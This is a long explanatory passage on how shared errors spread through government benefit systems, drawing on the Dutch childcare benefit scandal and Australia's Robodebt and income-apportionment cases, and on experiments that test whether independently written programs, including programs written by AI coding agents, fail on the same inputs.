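The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the bill themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax office reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Parents could appeal to a court whose rulings the tax office had to follow, but for years that court agreed with the tax office.

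Suppose a family's childcare costs 10,000 euros and the benefit covers 80%, or 8,000 euros, but the parents can only prove that they paid 9,500. A proportional rule would entitle them to 80% of 9,500, or 7,600 euros, so they would repay 400. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would have to repay all 8,000.

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required this, and lower courts generally followed it. A parent could notice the problem, appeal, argue the law correctly and still lose. Further appeals only gave the tax office more rulings to cite. On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned its reading and held that the tax office could award the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had paid, and could consider their circumstances when reclaiming money.

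A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the tax office, the administrative courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned a month later. The judges reviewed their own rulings in 2021 and concluded that they should have changed their approach earlier.

About 69,000 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros. These basic payments total more than 1.2 billion euros, and many families were still waiting for a decision on larger losses. The all-or-nothing reading had not harmed all of these parents, since the tax office had also wrongly treated many people as fraudsters. The office used software to help choose which claims to check, but the reading came from officials and judges.

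An appeal or internal review can expose an error only if whoever hears it might disagree with the agency. Australian tribunal members worked separately and rejected income averaging in about four out of five of the cases counted, but the department could ignore them. The Dutch court could bind both the tax office and the lower courts, so its misreading and its later correction spread to all of them.

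### Didn't the appeals work in the end?

Court cases did end Robodebt, and the Dutch court did correct itself. Even the unpublished Australian rulings gave relief to several hundred people, and Carney described the problem in a journal article in 2018, after the government had not renewed his appointment. The commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that the non-renewal was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney's article and another tribunal decision prompted the Department of Social Services to consult a law firm, which advised in a draft that August that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

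A program can make a great many decisions before a legal argument is resolved. Averaging continued for 986 days after Carney's first ruling. If the department raised the 470,000 debts at a steady pace from July 2015, about 290,000 of them came after that ruling, or nearly 300 a day. The true number could be higher or lower, because the scheme started slowly and the department suspended some averaging for part of 2017.

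The harm done before a correction depends on both how long the appeal takes and how fast the program processes cases. A tribunal that takes a year may correct one official's error soon enough, but a program could repeat its error in far too many cases by then.

### What test cases and class actions add

Hundreds of tribunal rulings had failed to stop averaging, but it ended only about nine months after Masterton's claim. Hers was a test case, which lawyers bring to settle a legal question that affects many people. A Federal Court ruling would have applied to every debt calculated in the same way, so the department could not have lost and continued averaging, as it had after the tribunal rulings.

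That gives an agency a strong reason to settle before the judge decides. NAV did this with the lawyer who worked in both Norway and Spain. The Australian government might have been able to do the same with Masterton, but Amato's case raised the same question a few months later. Supporting one test case after another takes money and persistence, so organisations such as legal aid services matter more here than any single claimant.

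A class action combines many people's claims, so an agency can't end it by paying one person. It also makes small claims worth pursuing. Few people could hire a lawyer to recover $1,900, but 373,000 such claims total more than $700 million. Repeated errors suit class actions well because one legal question can decide all the cases, which is seldom true of scattered errors. But even the people harmed by MiDAS could not sue as a group in *Cahoo*, because their experiences had differed.

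The Australian class action won compensation, but it didn't stop the averaging. Lawyers filed it on the day the minister announced that the practice would end. The 2021 settlement also came too early to draw on evidence that the royal commission later obtained, which justified a much larger payment.

### What an ombudsman can do

An ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, can examine a whole system without waiting for one person to win a case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and could ask the departments for their legal advice. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice. It later sent that advice with a newer opinion in favour of averaging, and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed in response to the original concerns.

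An investigation that relies on an agency's cooperation can make a wrong rule look more trustworthy. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 did not examine whether the scheme was lawful, but it included a letter from the department's head saying that it was. Both departments then cited the report in the scheme's defence. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report but removed it after the head of Human Services insisted that the legal position was "not uncertain". Two weeks later she received advice that Masterton was likely to win, and she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

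Ombudsmen can usually only recommend changes. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 families in August 2017, more than two years before the court changed its reading of the law.

### Changes since the royal commission

Five of the commission's 57 recommendations dealt with tribunal rulings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) gives their status as of November 2024.

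| Recommendation | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify cases that raise important legal or policy issues and tell senior officials | Ongoing |
| Train the agency's lawyers to take proper account of tribunal decisions | Ongoing |
| Bring significant decisions to the attention of the head of the Department of Social Services | Implemented |
| Publish first-tier welfare decisions that involve important points of law or policy | Implemented |
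| Bring back the Administrative Review Council, which advised on the review system | Ongoing |

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it has a panel whose guidance other members must take into account. A ruling like Carney's would now be harder to hide, and members in later cases could read it.

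Other reforms have taken longer. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* credits the government with strengthening the Ombudsman's powers but notes that the government still recovers debts under review unless the person asks for a pause. The commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

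Publication alone would not have been enough in 2017, because the department already had Carney's ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's 2021 statement that the government could have spared people the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. None of the five recommendations would require an agency to do either.

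## Can one correction repair every past case?

A ruling against an agency corrects its future decisions, but the agency still has to deal with those it has already made. Software seems to make this easy. If one line of code caused all the errors, a programmer could correct it and rerun the old cases, and the agency could pay everyone the difference.

One correction can repair every past case only if the agency still has the facts that the corrected rule requires, knows what the lawful rule is, and has the power to reopen old decisions, including those that nobody appealed and those that a tribunal has settled. Money must also be able to compensate people for what they lost.

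Anna's case may fail the first condition, because agencies collect the facts their current rule requires and may lack those needed for a different one. The court ruled that wages count in the month she earned them, but the program counted them by date of transfer, so the ministry had no reason to record which days she worked. The ministry can work out her May earnings from a calendar if she cleans the same offices every day, but it needs her employer's old rotas if her shifts vary.

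Australia had this problem with income apportionment, an unlawful way of assigning wages to benefit fortnights. It may have affected 5.5 million debts.

### One payslip, two fortnights

Until December 2020, Australian benefit law counted wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. Employers' pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights, and many payslips gave only a total. When staff could not tell how much belonged in each fortnight, they spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered. *Lessons in lawfulness*, a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip covered $1,120 earned in one benefit fortnight and $280 earned in the next. Spreading the pay put $700 in each.

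Moving wages between fortnights can raise or lower the total benefit. In a simplified example, a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone who earns $1,400 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get nothing and then $500. If the agency spreads the wages evenly, it calculates $200 a fortnight, or $400 in total, and concludes that it overpaid by $100. If the person earned only $400, the correct total would be $850, but spreading the wages would apply the $100 allowance in both fortnights and raise the total to $900.

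In *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, Klapdor works through an example with the actual unemployment benefit rates of March 2020. A casual worker's three pay periods overlap two benefit fortnights. Using the earnings as reported gives a total benefit of $526.50, but spreading them gives $463.80. A reviewer who spread the earnings would have billed the worker for the $62.70 difference.

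### Did staff or software make the mistake?

The practice goes back to at least 1991, and according to Klapdor, officials have been unable to find out when or why it started. Amendments in 2003 made it clearly unlawful for most payments, but staff continued it. Anderson says decision-makers misapplied the law because the agencies misunderstood it, and contrasts this with the automated debts of Robodebt.

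Software still played a part, because staff could use a calculator called MultiCal when they reworked someone's past entitlement. It had a section for "Casual Earnings Apportionment", according to an internal sampling report by Services Australia. So staff chose the method, but the tool probably did much of the arithmetic and made the method look official. As at NAV in Norway, most of the correlation between errors came from a misreading that staff shared.

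A law meant to simplify income reporting ended the practice by accident on 7 December 2020. From then on, the agency counted wages when the employer paid them. A senator had questioned the old method that October. Early in 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal told the agency to recalculate some debts, but it approved the method in other decisions.

The agencies told the Ombudsman about the problem only in February 2023, although the Ombudsman had been investigating complaints about delayed reviews for almost two years. They estimated then that about 100,000 cases were affected, counting only reviews and possible debts still awaiting a decision. The later estimate of 5.5 million included debts that people had repaid long ago.

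### What a recalculation would take

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, a 2025 impact analysis, reports that the 5.5 million debts belonged to about 3 million people and were worth $4.4 billion. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97% of them. More than half belonged to people who no longer received benefits.

These debts were counted as only "potentially" affected because the computer system did not record which method staff had used, so someone had to open each file to find out. Staff checked a sample of 970 debts that involved wages and found that 614 (63%) relied on income apportionment. The files contained enough evidence to recalculate 409 of the 614.

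| Result of recalculating | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, but still a debt | 243 | 59% |
| Reduced to zero, or money owed to the person | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
| Unchanged | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than $100. The sample left out debts from before 2003, and staff did not ask employers for missing records, so the change may have been larger or smaller for the other third of affected debts.

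The recalculated amounts were not necessarily what people should have received either. Staff completed 457 recalculations across the wider sampling exercise, which also covered tribunal cases and arrears. Only 21 were based entirely on the days when people earned the money. In 413, staff counted wages on the date of payment, which can also put earnings in the wrong fortnight.

Evidence was much scarcer for possible debts that nobody had yet assessed. In emails about an earlier sample, Services Australia (2023) reported enough evidence for a recalculation in 63 of 636 affected cases. Staff had presumably collected payslips when they raised a debt, but nobody had yet done so for the unassessed cases. The agency also ordered 893 people's older paper files from its archives, waited 12 weeks for them and could not find records in 20 cases.

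Staff also made mistakes in the recalculations. Checkers examined 506 and corrected 194. In the earlier sample, one recalculation had raised a debt by $25,779 before a checker caught the mistake. Recalculating everything by hand would have replaced one shared error with many separate ones, some larger than the original.

Services Australia estimated that a full recalculation would take an average of 7.5 hours for a simple debt and 30 for a complex one. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts needed recalculating and all of those were simple, the work would take about 26 million hours, or 3,000 people working for five years. The Department of Social Services values an hour of an employer's time at about $85. At that rate, even a simple recalculation costs around $640, while the error it corrects is typically below $100.

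### Finding a lawful replacement

The agencies accepted that they should not have spread wages across fortnights, but their lawyers disagreed about what to do when nobody could tell which fortnight the wages belonged to. The Solicitor-General declined to advise until the lawyers had tried to settle it among themselves. In April 2024 the tribunal chose a test case, which then went to the Federal Court.

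Matthew Chaplin received Youth Allowance, a benefit for young people, in 2014 and 2015. He reported his pay after tax rather than before it, apparently without meaning to claim too much, and the department wanted $806.16 back. For some of his wages, the evidence no longer showed whether he had earned them in the fortnight of payment or the one before. Chaplin argued that the department had to ignore those wages, which would have reduced his debt.

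In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), Justices Thawley, Hespe and Kennett dismissed Chaplin's appeal. The majority held that the law did not allow officials to ignore money they knew he had received, and that they could count it in the fortnight it was paid.

The judgment came on 15 July 2025, almost five years after the senator's question. Because the error was shared, one ruling settled the method for everyone, but the payslips were still missing.

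Some cases were also hard to reopen. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, reports that the agencies believed they could not revisit debts the tribunal had decided. They also pointed out that the law limited back payments for underpaid people who had never asked for a review. Anderson acknowledges these obstacles but replies that the government could use discretionary compensation or change the law.

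Delays in correcting the error also caused losses. By September 2023, people who had asked for a review of an affected debt had waited 427 days on average, against a target of 49. Some told Services Australia that the unresolved debt had affected their chances of getting a loan or a job. That November, two people convicted in cases involving income apportionment were still in custody. A refund could not restore the time they had spent there, although the calculation error alone does not show that they were innocent.

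### Six ways to deal with 5.5 million debts

The Department of Social Services compared six options. Three of them included retrospective validation, a law that declares past unlawful decisions to have been lawful.

| Option | Paperwork costs over ten years | Time needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep disputed cases on hold | No change | Indefinite | −3 |
| Waive every potentially affected debt | $18.2 million saved | Years | −1 |
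| Recalculate every affected debt | $1,422 million | Many years | −8 |
| Validate the old method | $2.8 million | Shortest | 1 |
| Validate it and waive up to $200 of each debt on hold | About $0.8 million saved | Fairly short | 1 |
| Validate it and offer payments | $58.7 million | Until June 2029 | 2 |

The costs cover only paperwork for claimants, employers, banks and community groups. They exclude the government's spending, such as the roughly $4 billion it would have had to refund under a full waiver.

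Senior officials scored each option by rating its fairness and timeliness from −3 to 3 for six groups, averaging the two ratings for each group and adding up the results. People with affected debts therefore counted no more than employers and banks. The full waiver scored highest on fairness alone, with 3 points against 1 for validation with payments, but the payments option won overall because it would be faster.

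The department had reasonable arguments against a full waiver. In more than 90% of the recalculated cases, the person still owed something, and 37% of the debts in the sample did not involve income apportionment. The department also argued that a waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay other debts to the government.

In *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, Anderson (2025) answered that treating the two groups differently might be fair, because an agency had acted unlawfully towards only one of them. He had suggested in 2023 that a large-scale waiver might be the fairest approach, but at that time the agencies were still talking about 100,000 cases.

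### What Parliament did

Australia's Parliament chose to validate past decisions and provide payments. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* came into force in stages from 4 December 2025. Under it, a decision about wages from July 1991 to December 2020 is no longer invalid merely because staff used income apportionment. The Act does not validate Robodebt's averaging, and it preserves some Federal Court claims.

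It also changes how officials must treat wages from those years in future decisions. They first try to identify the fortnight in which the person earned the money. If they can't, but know the pay period, they spread the wages across it, as staff used to do. If they don't know the pay period either, they count the wages when the person received them, which was the solution in *Chaplin*. Less than five months after that ruling, Parliament had legalised spreading wages across the pay period, a method for which the agency usually had the data.

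People can apply for a payment for each affected debt between September 2003 and December 2020. According to *Australian Government*, a guide from the Tasmanian community services body TasCOSS, the payment equals the debt if it was under $200. The payment is $200 for debts from $200 to under $2,000, $400 for debts from $2,000 to under $5,000, and $600 for debts of $5,000 or more.

The payment does not depend on whether income apportionment had made the debt too high or too low. This avoids recalculating each debt, and since the median error was under $100, most successful applicants will probably receive more than they lost. But some errors were much larger. In the 2023 sample of unassessed cases, one recalculation reduced the debt by $7,388. People who were underpaid but never had a debt get nothing.

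Most affected debts will not lead to a payment. The department expected about 900,000 people to submit applications covering 1.6 million debts, of which about 1 million would qualify. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts were affected, that 1 million is fewer than three in ten of the affected debts. Some of the others are too old for the scheme, and many people will not know that they can apply.

Anderson warned that a 12-month application period might be too short to reach everyone. Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, although the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* allows an extension of up to a year in some cases. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue over how the agency calculated the debt.

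Anderson's more serious objection was that the bill did not directly address criminal cases. Prosecutors must prove the facts of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and some people may have been convicted of taking a sum that the agency had miscalculated. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, people found guilty of fraud related to a debt cannot get a payment for it, so the scheme excludes some of the people the error may have hurt most.

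*Delivering a Fairer, More Efficient Social Security System* (Gallagher and Plibersek, 2025) announced $300 million for the payments and other changes. Services Australia (2026) told applicants to expect decisions from July 2026. According to its *Information about income apportionment*, it had planned to start writing in June to people whose repayments were on hold and to give them four weeks to arrange to pay.

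### When separate mistakes are cheaper to repair

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began correcting underpaid state pensions in January 2021. Some of the errors dated back to 1985, and most of the people affected were women. Caseworkers were supposed to set reminders to review a pension later, for instance when a woman's husband reached pension age, but they often failed to set them or act on them. The lapses were separate, but the clumsy reminder system made all of them more likely.

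Computer searches identified pensioners who might have been underpaid, and staff then checked the records by hand. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the department expected to repay about £1 billion, an average of £8,900 for each person it could trace. The department expected to spend about £24 million on staff, roughly 2% of the repayments. It planned to finish by the end of 2023, but its review of widows' pensions continued into 2024.

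The British errors were more scattered than the Australian one, yet far cheaper to repair in relation to the money at stake. Each pensioner had lost a lot, and the department could usually establish from its records what it owed. A rough formula shows what drives the cost:

cost of repair = L + cN + kn

Here L is the cost of settling the law, N is the number of files to search, c is the cost of searching each file, n is the number of wrong decisions, and k is the cost of correcting each decision. A shared error reduces L because one ruling covers every case. It reduces c and k only if the agency's records identify the affected cases and contain the facts needed to apply the correct rule.

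Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit claim comes close to a case where one correction can repair every past error, because a program could use recorded paydays to find similar claimants and recalculate their benefit with almost no work per case. With income apportionment, people had to read old files both to find the affected debts and to correct them, as they would have if every debt had contained a different mistake.

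One correction in the same Australian Act did work in bulk. It waived amounts below $250 that Services Australia had recorded but not yet raised as debts. The title of Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to Waive 1.2 Million Welfare Debts* indicates the scale. Nobody had to investigate how these amounts arose, because the only fact that mattered was their size, which was already in the system.

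### Does a larger error make a change of law more tempting?

The government said validation would avoid the great cost of recalculating potentially millions of debts. If income apportionment had affected a hundred people, Services Australia could have corrected their debts in a few weeks, and a special law would have been hard to justify. An agency may therefore escape the consequences of a very large error more easily than those of a small one.

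Shared errors also make such laws easier to write. Parliament could describe income apportionment in four steps of arithmetic and declare decisions that used it valid. To cover millions of unrelated mistakes, it would have had to validate almost anything officials had done.

Not every such law is an abuse. Income apportionment used real payslips, the typical error was small, and a full recalculation would have increased many debts while taking staff away from current claims. But a large number of debts doesn't by itself justify such a law, since the government cancelled about 470,000 Robodebt debts and later excluded that scheme from the Act.

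Less convincingly, the department also treats the fact that the practice "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades" as evidence that it was reasonable. But a mistake that all staff share is easy to overlook, and most people with a debt had no way of knowing how the agency had calculated it.

Delay also strengthened the case for validation. When the agencies learned of the problem in October 2020, the newest affected payslips were weeks old and many employers still had the supporting records. By the time Parliament acted, those payslips were at least five years old. If a government validates old decisions because the evidence is gone, it should have to show that it tried to preserve the evidence once it knew of the error.

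## Do independently written programs fail on different inputs?

An agency could try to catch a program's error in the first case it affects instead of repairing old decisions. It could have three teams write the benefits program separately, run every claim through all three versions and pay the amount that at least two of them produce. If one program counts Anna's wages by the date of the bank transfer and the other two count them by the month she earned them, she gets her 300 euros. The mismatch also gives staff a reason to check the program that produced the different result.

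N-version programming means running N versions of a program and going by the majority result. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in the late 1970s, borrowing from hardware, where engineers do the same with three copies of a component. Identical copies protect against a part that breaks at random, but identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so separate teams have to write the versions.

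Systems that ran two versions of a program were in use by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

### What independence would achieve

Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, any two of them will both fail on about one input in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million, a failure rate more than 300 times lower than a single program's. If all three fail on exactly the same inputs, voting is no more reliable than using one program.

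The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that teams working separately would seldom make errors that coincide. Some supporters expected voting to work so well that the individual programs would need less testing. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the conjecture directly. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, based on up to 100 simulated radar echoes. It did this by checking fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and combining the answers.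 Each program produced 241 true-or-false results for each input.

The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the right answers, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set of 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them and hidden the overlap the experiment was meant to measure.

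Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. The reference answers came from a 28th program, which had been tested on several million cases in an earlier experiment. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference answer. A mistake common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, so the true overlap may have been larger than measured.

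Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. Of these, 551 caused two programs to fail, 343 caused three, 242 caused four and 119 caused five or more, including two inputs that caused eight to fail.

Even independent programs would sometimes fail on the same input, so the 1,255 has to be compared with the number expected by chance. If one program fails on *f* of the million inputs and another on *g*, independence predicts that both will fail on about *f* × *g* / 1,000,000 of them. For the two least reliable programs, which failed 9,656 and 2,297 times, that is about 22 inputs. Adding up the predictions for every pair gives 128, but this counts an input more than once if three or more programs fail on it. Correcting for that leaves about 127, which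 is about a tenth of the observed 1,255. A recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives 127.

If the programs failed independently, the observed number would vary around 127 from one set of a million inputs to the next, with a standard deviation of about 11, the square root of 127. The statistic z is the difference between the observed and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations. Knight and Leveson calculated z = 100.51, which implies an expected number closer to 126, perhaps because of rounding. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

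One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

### The missing 180 degrees

One of the shared mistakes was to check only for an angle of 0 degrees when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this test by choosing one point and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points lie in the same direction, but it is 180 degrees if the chosen point is between them.

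This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but all 37 of those inputs were among the 231. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a weak grasp of geometry rather than to the specification, which asked for points on a line and left the method to the programmer.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some faults looked unrelated but still made programs fail on the same inputs. They concluded that certain inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Others had already developed this idea into a theory of input difficulty.

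### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their result.

The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 test cases inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own work, and that the 200 cases were only an entry requirement. Their programs also failed far less often, on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment at UCLA, Avizienis's university, though the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard.

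The critics also considered the task too small to allow real diversity, since its specification was six pages long and the one for their own later experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the later specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. This seems right, at least for comparing outputs.

UCLA's later experiment, with six programs in six languages, did not test independence, because the researchers counted faults and did not measure how often programs failed on the same input. It was said to have given a different result because only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. A NASA study did test independence, on 20 programs that its teams wrote by methods close to those the critics recommended, and also rejected it.

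The objection that students are not professionals is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students. They added that one of their own programmers had more than ten years of professional experience and still shared failures with a complete beginner, but that is only one person. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection software. When the teams compared their programs, they found no design mistakes. All seven remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them appeared in two of the three programs. So better programmers may well share fewer coding mistakes, but they still depend on the specification.

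Bishop also suspects that the missile task was close to a worst case. It combines many conditions with "or", and an "or" statement is true if any part is true. A program that wrongly evaluates one part as false therefore still gives the right answer unless all the other parts are false too. Because every program receives the same inputs, even unrelated mistakes tend to cause failures on the same ones. He estimates that this alone could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times more common than if the programs failed independently. But the NASA task left little room for such masking, and its programs still failed together more often than independent programs would.

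The best evidence for the critics came later, from a team that included one of them. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, had 34 student teams in Hong Kong write the same aircraft navigation software as in the NASA study, but from a corrected specification and with about 1,200 acceptance tests. Only four programs failed on any of 100,000 further inputs. There were 57 coincident failures, compared with about 63 expected from the failure counts if the programs had failed independently.

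Despite that near match, individual pairs of programs differed from what chance predicts. One pair failed together 25 times where chance predicts eight, while another never failed together although chance predicts 17. With only four faulty programs, the total could easily have come out differently. Still, the study suggests that a clear specification and thorough testing can remove most of the shared failures along with the others.

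### The same task for coding agents

Writing a program several times used to cost several times as much, which confined the method mostly to aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification.

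The researchers combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case entry test. The researchers then tested the remaining 48 on a million random inputs.

More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115 (z = 29.2). Using different agents or programming languages did not prevent these shared failures. Among the programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

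Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 centered on the middle of the long side contains all three, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake uses the larger circle and reports that they don't. In a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the two circles are the same and the mistake has no effect, which helps explain how these programs passed 200 random tests.

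A few failures arose instead because the specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does under the prescribed rounding rule. Some programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different angle from the reference program and were counted as failing on borderline inputs. Calling that an error is a little harsh, as it would be for an official who adopts a defensible reading of a statute and later learns that the court prefers another.

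### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and counted a trio as failing on an input if at least two of its programs got it wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. One very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average of 387. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting works best against a bad program like this, because any two sound programs can outvote it. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios.

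The other 5,452 trios failed an average of about 416 times each, and the worst failed 419 times. A single shared mistake seems to explain this. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures. If all 18 made the circle mistake, voting would not correct it in any trio with at least two of them. There are 5,406 such trios, close to the 5,452 that failed.

The table compares this with the 1986 programs. The expected figures for trios follow from the failure counts of the individual programs.

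| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, trio | About 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

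The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but voting helped them less, cutting their failures by a factor of three compared with about 17 for the students. The students had made a wider range of mistakes, while most of the agents' faulty programs probably had the same one. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so a second run could give somewhat different numbers.

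### More problems and more models

Both experiments used a single task, and programmers may be unusually likely to make the same mistakes in geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve AI models attempted each problem in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest.

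About two thirds of the pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. The overlap was even greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible gain in reliability voting achieved. They counted a program or group of programs as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for groups of five. If failures had been independent, groups of five would have reached about 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain. For groups of three, it achieved 43%. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the instructions made almost no difference.

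On a similar measure, the 1986 trios achieved about 94% of the reduction in failures that independence would have brought, and the trios of coding agents achieved about 66%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a trio that fails on one input in a million gets almost full credit here but none under the stricter test. But they show that voting can deliver most of its benefit even when coincident failures are ten times as common as they would be under independence.

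Programs that fail on different inputs may still have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. On this problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

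The study did not include the largest models available at the time, and stronger models had more distinctive failures. The most reliable model tested, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone, and no combination of models scored higher.

A human-written program and an AI-written one may fail together less often than two programs of the same kind. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier. It counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, which assumes that someone can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. On one task, among programs that failed on an average of one input in 10,000, two human-written programs failed together 168 times less often than one failed alone. The factor was about 3,340 for two AI-written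 programs and about 6,340 for one of each. It would have been 10,000 if the programs had failed independently.

In some groups on that task, the human and AI programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, because inputs that were hard for one were easier for the other. Independent failures are therefore not the best result a pair can achieve. But there were only three tasks, all short arithmetic puzzles, and on one of them human pairs did better than AI pairs among the most reliable programs.

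### What an agency could expect from a second program

In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more. The newer experiments are consistent with this. An agency would greatly overestimate its protection if it assumed that programs fail independently, but it would still benefit from comparing them.

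The agency might still do better to choose the best single program, as the result for GPT-OSS suggests, but it would have to know which program is best. Contest problems come with tests and reliable reference answers, but the agency has no such answers when the doubt is about what a statute means. A disagreement between two programs may then be its only warning.

An agency can also delay a decision when its programs disagree, which an aircraft usually cannot do. In the 1986 experiment, a trio counted as failed whenever two of its programs were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Critics objected that such a system would detect the disagreement and give no answer rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a plane about to land, but a benefits office can send the claim to an official and pay a few days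 later.

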